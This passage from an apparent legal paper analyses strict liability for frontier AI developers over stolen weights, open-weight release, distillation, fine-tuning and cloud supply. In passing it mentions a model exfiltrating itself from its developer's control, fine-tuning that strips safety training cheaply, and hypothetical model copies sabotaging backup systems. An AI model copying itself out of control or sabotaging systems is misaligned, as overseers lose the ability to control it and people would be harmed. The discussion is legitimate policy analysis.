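Under section 522 of the Second Restatement, a person carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable even if the harm results from the unexpected "innocent, negligent or reckless conduct of a third person". If a tester's employee carelessly left M's weights on a public server, D could not escape liability by blaming the employee, assuming D's activity qualified as abnormally dangerous. But T acted deliberately, and vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) points out that the Restatement takes no position on deliberate conduct by a third person.

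In *Klein v. Pyrodyne Corporation* (Guy, 1991), Washington's highest court rejected section 522. On 4 July 1987, a shell at a public fireworks display flew 500 feet sideways and exploded near the crowd, setting Danny Klein's clothes on fire and injuring his eyes. The display company blamed the manufacturer for a faulty shell. The court wrote that another person's conduct relieves the defendant of strict liability only if it was unforeseeable in relation to the extraordinary risk the activity created. A faulty shell was foreseeable, so the company was strictly liable.

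*Klein* concerned possible negligence, not crime, but a court could apply the same test to theft. D could hardly call the theft unforeseeable after spending money to prevent it. D might more successfully argue that T's use of the copy was unforeseeable, although sabotage is one of the main reasons people worry about stolen models.

English law is more favourable to the defendant. The rule in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) imposes strict liability when something dangerous escapes from a person's land, but the "act of a stranger" is a defence. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), someone blocked a basin in a Melbourne building and left the tap running, and the water damaged a tenant's stock on a lower floor. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, held that the owner was not responsible because a third person's malice, not his own default, had caused the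 escape. LawTeacher's *Rickards v Lothian* described this as good law in March 2026. On this approach, D would be liable only if its own failings had let T in, which is close to negligence.

The Harvard scholar Joseph Beale took an even narrower view. In a passage that *Proximate Cause Explained* quotes, he wrote that once an explosive reaches an adult's hands, the first holder's force "has ceased to be an active danger". By that reasoning, D's responsibility would end as soon as T had the copy. The Florida court did not accept this for anthrax.

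### Does harm years later still come from storage?

The Alaska court's reasoning depended on an explosion at the storage site, but weights on a disk cannot injure the neighbours. D would argue that the danger in the water-supply case came from running M, not storing it. The victims would answer that the main danger of storing weights is that someone will copy and misuse them, and that this is what happened.

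The victims describe the risk better, but their description creates a problem for them under the Third Restatement, which has the judge assume that all actors take reasonable care. Storing explosives is dangerous even if nobody commits a crime, because they can go off by accident. But if theft is the only danger in storing M, no danger remains under that assumption. A possession rule would therefore probably need a statute, at least in states that follow the Third Restatement.

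Distance alone is a weak reason to excuse D. A thief steals weights to use them elsewhere, and the anthrax in *Stevens* had allegedly travelled by post from a laboratory to Florida. Stolen weights differ more in how many times they can be used. The 80,000 pounds of explosives near Anchorage could explode only once, and an insurer could have counted the buildings within a few miles. T can sell copies of M to a hundred buyers, who can each use it for years and pass it on. Anthrax can multiply too, but growing it and turning it into a weapon takes skill and equipment.

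D's liability may shrink over time without any special rule, because other models improve. If a buyer used M to attack a hospital eight years after the theft, D could argue that the buyer would otherwise have used an equally capable free model. If the court agreed, the victims would fail the ordinary test of causation, because the harm would have happened anyway. This argument would work sooner for common abilities than for rare ones, such as designing pathogens.

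The best argument for making possession a covered activity is that it would give D a reason to delete dangerous models it hardly uses. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that someone will steal M, and that a stolen copy would cause $1 billion in harm. Extra security costing $4 million a year would halve the risk and prevent $10 million in expected harm. D should buy it under either strict liability or negligence. But $10 million a year in expected harm would remain. If M were an old model that earned D only $3 million a year, strict liability would give D a reason to delete it. Under negligence, D could keep M, because it had already taken reasonable care.

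### Proposals that cover stolen models

In a November 2023 statement on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, Arnold asked Congress to consider two options: holding developers strictly liable for harm caused by malicious use of stolen models, and creating a duty to keep weights secure. Arnold argued that without reform, courts might treat a criminal's act as breaking the chain of causation, and victims could sue only "small, hostile actors with limited funds".

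Arnold acknowledged that even careful security sometimes fails. Strict liability that covered stolen weights but not published ones could also encourage developers to publish their weights, since public weights can't be stolen. The statement suggested limiting the rule to the largest developers or adding a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet set conditions. But if good security were one of those conditions, a court would again have to judge how careful the developer had been, as it would in a negligence case.

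The statement was firmer about "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. It told Congress to create strict liability for the resulting harm, not just to consider it. There would be no thief, so D could not rely on a stranger's act. The risk would also exist even if everyone involved behaved well, which makes it a better basis than theft for calling the storage of weights abnormally dangerous.

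The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act does not mention theft, but its general liability clause appears to cover D because D joined the chain of development by training M. If T's sabotage seriously injured 500 people, D would have to pay unless a court found D's contribution too remote or read the designation clause as requiring a release. T and the tester who lost the weights would normally owe nothing under the Act, which covers only frontier developers.

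The bill could treat D more harshly for losing M than for publishing it. Its clause on open-weight releases covers only reasonably foreseeable harm within five years of release, but neither limit applies to stolen weights. If T stole M in 2027 and used it to cause a catastrophe in 2034, D could be liable. D would have a better defence if it had published M in 2027. A legislature could apply the same five-year limit to theft, but it would need to decide when the period began, since D might not know when the theft happened, or even that it had.

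### Distillation without stolen weights

A rival that distils M does not obtain M's weights. It trains a new model on M's answers, often collected through ordinary customer accounts. The new model has different weights, and it may also have a different design or lack M's safeguards.

A possession rule would not make D liable for harm the rival's model causes, because no weights left D's control. A deployment rule might, because D sold the access that made distillation possible, but D would argue that a different model caused the harm. Under a training rule, the rival, unlike T, would have trained a model, and it would be strictly liable for that model if it met the rule's threshold. D would be liable for the rival's model only if the rule also covered models derived from M, as the ARCH Act does.

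There is less reason to make D pay for distillation than for theft. T's copy behaves as D trained it to until someone changes it, whereas the rival chose how to train its model and which safeguards to include. D can still take precautions against distillation, such as limiting the number of questions per account and closing accounts that appear to be collecting training data. D's logs of customer requests may also help show where the rival's training data came from, but they would not record T's use of a stolen copy on a private computer.

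## Open-weight release and later modified use

D may also choose to publish M's weights. A release rule would make publication the covered activity, so D would be strictly liable for harm from M wherever anyone ran it, including harm from versions that other people had modified. A company that sold access to its model without publishing the weights would be liable only for negligence.

### What publication changes

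In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. In August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people have since downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have reversed this release. It could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work.

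If many companies build products on the same flawed model, all of those products can fail in the same way, and a corrected version helps only the companies that install it. The publisher also can't spot patterns of abuse or connect an attack to a particular user. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists these problems even though one of the two organisations behind it, Z.AI, is a Chinese company that publishes its own models.

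People with the weights can also remove a model's safeguards much more easily than customers of a hosted model can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that many users have neither the skill nor a reason to do this, but that determined criminals are a concern. Casper and colleagues report that people have already altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Once someone posts such a version, others can use it without knowing how to make it.

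Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards by accident, so U's diagnostic version of M could lose some of them without U noticing. But the largest models need expensive hardware and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

### The case that release is the dangerous act

Publication is the last point at which D can prevent harm from other people's copies of M. A release rule would make D consider all of that harm before giving up control, but would leave D free to train and study M under ordinary negligence law. The rule could also apply to a publisher that did not train the model. If D sold M's weights to another company that then published them, the buyer would be strictly liable.

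Genetically modified organisms are a closer comparison to open weights than dynamite is, because they can multiply and nobody can recall them once they have spread. Germany's Genetic Engineering Act makes those who release such organisms strictly liable for damage caused by their engineered properties. A legislature can therefore treat release itself as a dangerous activity, even if the damage occurs much later and somewhere else.

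Without a statute, a US court would find it harder to treat the release of model weights as abnormally dangerous. Judges have usually refused to apply that doctrine to sellers of dangerous things, and under the Third Restatement they must assume that everyone takes reasonable care. Most of the added danger of publication comes from people who misuse the model, so a court making that assumption would not count it. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release makes humans more likely to lose control of AI than closed release does. The remaining risk is of accidents, such as a flaw that spreads to many products, and a judge might not consider that risk "highly significant", which is the level the Restatement requires.

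It is also unclear how much of the risk D could remove before publishing. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering dangerous biology out of the training data produced models that knew much less about it. Another team tried filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Filtering out hacking knowledge is also difficult, since defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. If filtering became reliable, a publisher that skipped it would probably be negligent, and strict liability would have less risk left to cover.

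### What open release is good for

Opponents of a release rule argue that publication has benefits that hosting cannot provide. Researchers trying to understand how a model produces its answers usually need to inspect and alter its weights, which they can't do through a programming interface. DeepSeek published its R1 model, for example, which let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Ramakrishnan argues that even someone who wanted all frontier development to stop could reasonably favour some open releases while that development continues, because they allow independent safety research and keep a few companies from controlling the technology.

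Publishing a model's weights also helps people who can't or don't want to depend on a developer's servers. A hospital's security team can run an open model on its own machines, adapt it to its own network and keep patient records inside the building. Others can adapt a model to languages that large developers neglect, or use it where there is no reliable internet connection.

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, expect start-ups and researchers around the world to build on open tools because these are cheap and easy to modify. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and so has money at stake. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that such development would suffer if states made developers liable for how others use or modify their models. The R Street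 Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends instead that the law shield open developers from liability to a degree that depends on the risk.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a US Commerce Department agency concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but that the government should prepare to act as models improved. Open models have improved a great deal since. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on hands-on laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b. Open models have therefore become more dangerous since 2024, but publishing another one may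 add less danger than it would have then.

The same reasoning applies to hacking, where Ramakrishnan thinks publishing one more capable model may often be desirable because it helps defenders more than attackers. He cites an August 2024 statement by the US government's cybersecurity agency that security experts generally hold this view of publishing security tools, partly because attackers often get such tools anyway. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how AI will change the balance between attack and defence.

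Suppose publishing M would enable attacks costing $40 million and prevent attacks costing $100 million. Society would be $60 million better off, but under strict liability D could owe up to $40 million and would collect nothing for the attacks publication prevented. Under negligence, a jury could find publication reasonable, and D would then owe nothing.

This argument depends on attackers having alternatives, so it does not help a developer that is the first to publish a model with a dangerous new ability. A statute could limit strict liability to abilities that no published model had at the time of release. Courts would then have to compare models, which is difficult but probably easier than estimating every benefit of publication.

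### Giving a model away

D might also argue that it should not have to pay for harm from something it gave away. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, disagrees. He traces the idea that open-source developers deserve special treatment to charitable immunity, an old rule that often prevented people from suing a charity whose carelessness had injured them. Most US states have abandoned that rule. Choi accepts that publishing code can be generous and very useful, but thinks the publisher still owes other people reasonable care.

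Choi's earlier article *Tainted Source Code* (2025) compared donated code to donated food and blood. At common law, donating food rather than selling it did not affect liability. Legislatures later gave donors some protection, but not complete immunity. Since 1996, for example, a federal law has protected people who donate food to nonprofits in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent. Most states exempt blood suppliers from strict liability but not from negligence.

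These comparisons are a good argument against complete immunity for developers, but they do not show that publishing weights is abnormally dangerous. The blood laws weigh against strict liability, because legislators exempted a valuable activity from it while keeping the duty of care.

*Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson 2025) proposes holding open and proprietary AI to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research. Under this proposal, a university would have some protection if it published a small experimental model, but D could not escape liability simply by making M free.

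### The ARCH Act's open-weight clause

Section 5(d) of the Future of Life Institute's model bill deals separately with open release. It applies to a frontier developer that releases "model weights or other technical artifacts" enabling others to deploy a high-capability model. The bill never properly defines a high-capability model. The reference to weights is helpful because openness is a matter of degree, as *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) emphasises. The clause would still apply if D published M's weights but kept its training data secret.

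The clause applies only to publishers that are frontier developers, which excludes some makers of capable models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored about the same as gpt-oss-120b but took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 3% of the bill's threshold. The clause doesn't apply to Moonshot unless it has trained another model with much more compute.

D is liable for harm from "any deployment of, or model derived from" what it released. This covers an exact copy of M run by a stranger as well as U's modified version. It may also cover models that the bill's general clause does not. If someone reduced M to a program that only designed pathogens, it might no longer count as a frontier model, because it would not work in two areas of human thinking. D could still be liable for it as a model derived from M.

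The harm must be "reasonably foreseeable". Courts usually require only that a defendant could have foreseen the general type of harm, not the details. If D had tested whether M could help someone make a biological weapon, it could hardly call a biological attack unforeseeable. But if copies of M at many companies began sabotaging backup systems, and no researcher had ever seen a model do anything similar, D would have a good argument that it was not liable. Another part of the bill rules out the defence that a model "acted unexpectedly", but D could reply that the victims still have to prove foreseeability. If a court agreed, the clause would protect victims least when a model behaved unpredictably, and unpredictable behaviour is one of the main reasons for preferring strict liability to negligence.

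Finally, the harm must occur within five years of release. Section 5(b), the general clause, covers models that D hosts and requires neither foreseeability nor harm within a set period.

| Catastrophic harm from M | D hosts M | D published M and only the open-weight clause applies | D published M and both clauses apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable, two years after launch | D is liable | D is liable | D is liable |
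| Unforeseeable, two years after launch | D is liable | D is not liable | D is liable |
| Foreseeable, six years after launch | D is liable | D is not liable | D is liable |

Victims would argue that both clauses apply, because the bill's "chain of development" expressly includes developers that release weights. They would add that the open-weight clause would still have a purpose, since it covers derived models too narrow to be frontier models. D would reply that a specific clause normally overrides a general one. D's reading seems better, because a legislature would be unlikely to write two limits that victims could ignore in almost every case.

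On that reading, the bill treats open release more leniently than hosting, although a publisher has less control over the danger. D chose to give up that control, knowing that the copies would remain in use. This weakens the argument that the limits are fair because D can do little about M once it has published the weights. A legislature that wanted to treat open release and hosting alike could state that the general clause applies to published models, and keep section 5(d) only for the narrower models derived from them.

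### The EU's exclusion for free software

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), excludes free and open-source software when its development or supply is not commercial. People injured by excluded software have to rely on other law, which usually requires them to prove fault. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

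An open-weight model may not count as free and open-source software. The directive's recitals describe such software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. Many developers publish weights without the training code, and some restrict how people may use them. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The classification has a limited effect, because the directive covers products only if someone supplies or uses them commercially.

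A developer can supply a model commercially without charging for it. The recitals treat software as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it and the supplier uses the data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If D required an e-mail address for each download and used the addresses for advertising, it would be supplying M commercially. Another example in the recitals is a product that a company gives away in a sponsorship campaign.

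By the same reasoning, D would probably be acting commercially if it published M to attract customers to its paid cloud service, but the directive does not mention this situation. heise online's *Software providers beware* reports that the scope of the exclusion is still under discussion. Uploading a model to an open repository is not commercial in itself, and publication by a nonprofit is in principle not commercial either.

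If D published M non-commercially and C built it into a product for sale, C, not D, would be liable for defects in M. The victim could still sue C, but D would have no reason under the directive to make M safer.

Even when publication is commercial, D may have better defences than if it hosted M. The defence that nobody could have discovered the defect is narrower for a product still under the manufacturer's control, because the court also considers knowledge gained after launch. If D launched M in 2027 and was still hosting it in 2030, the court would consider what researchers had learned in between, whereas if D had published M in 2027, it could argue that only the knowledge available then counted.

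Victims could reply that, under the European Union's definition, a manufacturer retains control as long as it can supply updates, and that D can always post a corrected version of M. A court would have to decide whether being able to offer an update that nobody has to install is enough for D to retain control.

### Would liability encourage publication?

A victim can recover from the developer only by proving that the model was involved, and the developer's logs won't help if the criminal used a downloaded copy. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish the weights, which is the riskier form of release. The problem also exists under negligence, but there the developer has to consider that a jury may find publication unreasonable.

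Suppose D could either host M or publish it, with the following results each year.

| | D hosts M | D publishes M |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to other people | $20 million | $50 million |
| Share that victims can trace to M | 80% | 10% |
| D pays under strict liability | $16 million | $5 million |
| D pays under negligence, if hosting is reasonable and publishing is not | Nothing | $5 million |

Under strict liability, D would save $11 million a year by publishing M, although harm to other people would increase by $30 million. Under negligence, D would save $5 million by hosting M instead. Hosting would be cheaper for D under strict liability only if victims could trace more than 32% of the harm from published copies.

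Negligence works this well only if juries see publication as careless. If they thought it reasonable, D would pay nothing either way. Liability is also only part of D's decision. A company that earns billions from selling access would not give up that revenue to save $11 million, so the effect would be strongest for a developer that earned little from hosting.

The tracing problem is probably smaller for the disasters that the ARCH Act covers. Police and intelligence agencies would investigate an attack that killed a hundred people more thoroughly than an ordinary online fraud, and they might find a copy of M on a suspect's computer.

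Strict liability could also discourage gradual release. Casper and colleagues recommend research into ways for developers to offer limited access before publishing a model, so that they can see how people use it and improve its safeguards. If D hosted M for six months first, victims could use D's logs to help them sue over anything that went wrong in that time, and D could avoid this by publishing M immediately.

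Researchers are working on ways to identify which model someone has used. Labels in a model's output are of limited help, because people running their own copies can turn off or remove them.

Courts have sometimes let victims recover damages without identifying the company that harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs were women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that many companies sold to prevent miscarriages. The women could not tell whose pills had injured them, so California's highest court allowed them to recover from manufacturers in proportion to market share. A court could try to divide liability for AI harm among publishers by downloads, but open models differ greatly in what they can do, whereas the DES manufacturers used the same formula. Download counts are also weak evidence of which model a criminal chose.

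A legislature could avoid the need for tracing by charging D at the time of publication. It could require D to pay into a compensation fund according to the total harm expected from M. In the example, D would pay $50 million a year if it published M and $20 million if it hosted M, so it would no longer gain from harm that nobody could trace. But the total harm would be difficult to estimate in advance.

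### Developers that US courts may not reach

Many American companies now use Chinese open-weight models. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said his company relied heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model from Alibaba that he described as good, fast and cheap.

Suppose X, a frontier developer in China, publishes a model. C downloads it and runs it as an agent, and the agent shuts down hospital networks across a US state. The ARCH Act would apply to X, since the Act covers catastrophic harm in the state wherever the developer is based. Suing X there would be harder, because the Constitution generally requires a defendant to have some connection of its own with the state.

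In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British company's metal-cutting machine seriously injured a New Jersey worker's hand. The US Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company in New Jersey, because the company had sold its machines through an independent American distributor and had not targeted that state. X would argue that it did even less, since it only posted a file that anyone could download. Victims would have a stronger case if X also sold access to customers in the state. A federal statute would also help, because when a claim arises under federal law, a federal court can sometimes consider a foreign company's connections with the whole country.

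Even if the victims won, they would have to collect the money. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and sells cloud services in the United States, and it would want to protect those interests. A smaller developer might have no American assets, and a Chinese court might refuse to enforce the judgment.

The ARCH Act exempts C, and nobody else would have to pay under it, so the victims would have to prove that C was negligent or find another basis for liability. An American developer that published an equally dangerous model would be strictly liable.

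This difference could lead American developers to stop publishing their models while American companies continued to use Chinese ones. Ramakrishnan notes that American open models may help the United States influence global norms for AI. That benefit would shrink if developers stopped publishing them. Foreign companies can escape other kinds of liability too, but open weights make the problem worse. A state could try to stop a foreign company from selling access to a hosted model, but it could do little about copies people had already downloaded.

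The EU's directive addresses foreign manufacturers by also making the importer liable. A US legislature could similarly impose strict liability for X's model on the first American company to offer it commercially. That company would have a reason to test the model and buy insurance, although it would know less about the model than X. The rule would not help if C had downloaded the model directly from X for its own use, because C would be the only importer.

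## Those who fine-tune or modify a model

When a modified version of M injures someone, both D and the person who changed M may have contributed to the harm. A rule for modifiers has to specify when changing a model makes someone strictly liable and when the change relieves the original developer of liability.

The answers depend partly on what the modifier did. U, the university, trains M to diagnose rare diseases. B, a small biotechnology company, trains it on laboratory protocols for growing viruses, which gives M a skill it lacked. H, a hobbyist, trains M to stop refusing dangerous requests and posts the result online. H's training adds no knowledge, because M already had the information it now provides. U's change is harmless if done carefully, but B's and H's changes add danger even if done carefully.

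### The careless university

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that supplies its newest model's weights to a university under a commercial agreement. The university fine-tunes the model carelessly, and the model misdiagnoses a patient. He thinks the university may properly be liable, but finds it "difficult to believe that any court" would hold the developer strictly liable as well. He makes an exception for a developer that had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

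He worries that such liability would discourage developers from supplying models for valuable uses. The maker of a model that only reads X-rays can predict most of the ways a hospital might adapt it, but D cannot predict most of the ways others might adapt M, which makes the risk hard to insure. Courts have had similar worries about component makers. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court refused to hold makers of pumps and valves liable for asbestos in other companies' parts. It doubted that manufacturers could insure against the hazards of every product that someone might use with theirs.

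Ramakrishnan also rejects the opposite view, which he attributes to some people in the industry, that the original developer should never be liable for what others do to its model. He would let courts set the limits through negligence law.

His prediction about the misdiagnosis is probably right, but only partly because of U's involvement. A misdiagnosis is also not the kind of harm that makes frontier AI a candidate for strict liability. Even if D had done the bad fine-tuning itself, the patient would probably still have had to prove negligence or a defect.

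The prediction is less convincing for a different kind of harm. Suppose U carelessly fine-tunes M for vaccine research, and a virus designed by M escapes and starts an epidemic. If the court had already classified D's activity as abnormally dangerous because of such accidents, U's negligence would not excuse D under section 522 of the Second Restatement. Ramakrishnan's example is a good argument against his target, strict liability for every harm a model causes, but a weaker one against a rule limited to catastrophes.

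### Cheap changes that add danger

H's change can cost very little. Ramakrishnan cites a 2023 experiment in which Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2, and the model kept its general abilities.

A developer can often avoid liability for a later change it could not have foreseen. That defense would not help D against H's victims if D had published M, because D knew somebody would remove the safeguards. D would have a better argument about B if it had fine-tuned M on similar material before release and found little improvement. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss, training it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking before publishing the weights.

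Experts can also measure what a modification did, because the original weights usually still exist. They could give the original M and H's version the same dangerous request 1,000 times each. If the original complied twice and H's version 950 times, H's change would explain nearly all of the difference. The two versions would score about the same on a test of knowledge about viruses, whereas B's version would score higher than the original. Experts can use such tests to distinguish an added capability from a removed safeguard, but not to settle how much of the blame belongs to D for building in the knowledge that H exposed.

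Without a statute, H would probably not be strictly liable. Fine-tuning in general is too common and too safe to count as abnormally dangerous. Removing the safeguards from a model that can design pathogens, and then distributing it, is much more likely to count. But H would rely on the gun cases, since other people do the damage, and on the Third Restatement's assumption that those people are careful. The victims would have a stronger claim in negligence, because H removed the main precaution. B would be more exposed to strict liability if it ran its version in its own laboratory and caused an accident there, since it would then be using the dangerous model instead of distributing it.

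### How the ARCH Act divides the cost

Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the frontier developers in a model's chain of development are jointly liable, including any that did "material fine-tuning, reinforcement-learning training, or other capability enhancement". The bill doesn't define "material". A frontier developer that only removed safeguards would probably be in the chain too. Removing safeguards is hard to describe as enhancing a capability, but the general definition also covers "modifying" a model.

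Suppose R, another frontier developer, fine-tunes M into a hacking agent that shuts down a hospital network, causing $1.5 billion in losses. If the victims collect everything from D, D can recover part of it from R. The court divides the cost by "proportionate causal contribution", considering:

- how far each developer's contribution to the model's capabilities caused the harm;
- how far each contributed to the way the model was set up when it did the harm;
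- how close each developer's actions were to the harm, in time and in function.

If the court attributed 70% to R, R would pay $1.05 billion and D would pay $450 million.

The bill gives no formula for reaching such a percentage, so a court would have to make a rough judgement. If M succeeds in 20% of attempted attacks and R's version in 80%, R could be said to have supplied three-quarters of the ability. But R's fine-tuning would have achieved nothing on an untrained model, so all of the ability also depended on D. Because the three considerations do not include carelessness, the court avoids a dispute over who took better precautions, but it also has no clear way to make a reckless modifier pay more.

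### A gap or a choice?

R is covered only because it has done a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. If H had made exactly the same changes, H would owe nothing under the Act. D could owe the full $1.5 billion, and the Act would give it no right to recover any of that from H. B and U would also owe nothing, for the same reason as H, and U has a separate exemption for accredited universities.

The general exemption for small modifiers is clearly deliberate. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists start-ups and university researchers among those the bill does not cover. A start-up could not pay for a catastrophe, and fear of liability might deter it from making useful changes.

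The exemption for people who deliberately remove safeguards looks more like a gap. The bill protects downstream companies partly because they can do little to make the model safer, but H deliberately made it more dangerous. H also doesn't fit the bill's description of exempt downstream developers as those who "incorporate, embed, wrap, orchestrate, or otherwise integrate" a model. H escapes liability only because the bill limits it to frontier developers.

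Closing the gap would bring in little money from hobbyists. It would matter more for a large software company that has billions of dollars but has never trained a frontier model. Such a company could strip M's safeguards, sell the result and leave D to pay under the Act, although the company could still be liable for negligence. A legislature could impose joint liability with D on anyone who knowingly removes a frontier model's safeguards and distributes the result. Ordinary fine-tuning would remain exempt.

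### Measuring a change by compute

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how changes this large will affect systemic risk. It also acknowledged that few modifications were likely to meet the test at the time.

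For ordinary fine-tuning, the usual estimate of training compute shows what this threshold measures:

(6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

The number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. The threshold applies equally to large and small models, as the Commission intended, but it does not depend on what the model learns from the text.

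Suppose M has 1 trillion parameters and D trained it on 17 trillion tokens, using 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A third of that is 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The token counts below are invented but plausible.

| Change to M | New tokens | FLOP | Share of original compute | Above one third? | Danger added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A publisher adds text in neglected languages | 6 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 35% | Yes | Little |
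| B adds virus-growing protocols | 100 million | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.0006% | No | Possibly a great deal |
| H trains away refusals | 10 million | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.00006% | No | Possibly a great deal |
| Someone gives M a laboratory robot to control | None | None | None | No | Possibly a great deal |

The publisher uses 60,000 times as much compute as B and is the only one to cross the threshold. Because the threshold is only indicative, the European Commission could still argue that B's change significantly increased systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, which would make that argument harder.

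A different threshold applies if the modifier doesn't know the compute used to train the original model and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a tenth of the figure for M. D could therefore affect whether U became a provider by keeping its own training compute secret.

The guidelines are not binding, and they concern safety duties under the AI Act, not compensation. But a legislature deciding which modifiers should be strictly liable might be tempted to copy the number.

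The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) was a safety bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and the governor vetoed the following month. It would have required developers to take reasonable care, but it did not impose strict liability. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. An earlier draft had set the threshold at a quarter of the original model's compute instead of a fixed number. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the earlier threshold required the original developers to tell modifiers how much compute their training had used.

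A quarter of M's compute is 2.55 × 10²⁵, close to the final bill's fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, a quarter would be 2.55 × 10²⁶, but the threshold would stay the same. As models grew, the threshold would therefore have covered changes that were smaller relative to the original training, but still none that used as little compute as H's.

The original developer also had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" did not create unreasonable risks. The bill was apparently meant to include copies fine-tuned below the threshold but, probably because of a drafting mistake, its literal text included them only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. On that reading, H's version might have been neither a new covered model nor a derivative, even though a copy that H had merely combined with other software would have been a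 derivative.

The Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected to the bill's focus on expensive, large-scale models because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The objection applies equally to fine-tuning, since once a developer has paid for the original training, someone else can turn the model into a dangerous specialised one for almost nothing.

### Changes the developer could have foreseen

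Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, liability for modifications depends on foreseeability instead of compute. Anyone who makes an unforeseeable "substantial alteration" to M's capabilities, behaviour or risks is treated as the manufacturer, in place of D, for any harm the alteration causes. Routine fine-tuning does not count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change D should have known the release would enable. D must prove that the alteration was substantial and that it caused the harm.

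If D had published M, it could hardly use this exception for H's version. D might succeed with the exception against B's victims if B had discovered a new training method that nobody expected to work. B would then be the manufacturer, but might be unable to compensate them.

H could be liable alongside D under this bill. The bill's definition of a frontier developer has an "or" where the ARCH Act's has an "and", so controlling a frontier model is enough, even without a large training run. This broader definition could also cover U, unless U's diagnostic version qualified for the bill's exclusion of single-task models.

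*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, has a similar rule. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

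Under this definition, a company that removed M's safeguards and sold the result would not have made a substantial modification if D's risk assessment had predicted that people would remove them. The company would therefore not become a manufacturer on that ground. Oddly, a more thorough risk assessment by D could mean that fewer modifiers take on D's responsibilities. H would probably avoid a manufacturer's liability in any case, because H gave the model away for no commercial purpose.

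D could defend itself by proving that M was probably not defective when D put it on the market. It could not use that defence for a substantial modification within its control, which includes changes by others that D authorises. Fine-tuning through D's interface would probably count as such a modification. It is less clear whether a licence that lets anyone modify downloaded weights authorises every change they make.

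A modifier that becomes a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification did not affect. A garage that rebuilds a car's brakes can easily show that it left the steering alone. U would find this much harder, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model. U's best evidence would be an expert's test showing that the original M gave the same wrong diagnosis from the same patient's records.

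## Cloud providers and other suppliers

P, the cloud provider, neither changed M nor chose what to do with it. But D could not have trained M without P's machines, and P may be richer than D. Other suppliers are in a similar position. Investors pay for the training, data companies sell the text, and hosting sites store the weights that strangers download. Whether any of them is strictly liable depends on whether supplying what an activity needs counts as carrying it on.

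### What P does, sees and can stop

In a typical training run, the cloud provider supplies thousands of connected chips with power, cooling and storage, and replaces the chips that fail. The developer writes the training code, chooses the data and starts the run. Once the model is finished, the provider may also rent the developer the machines that run it for customers.

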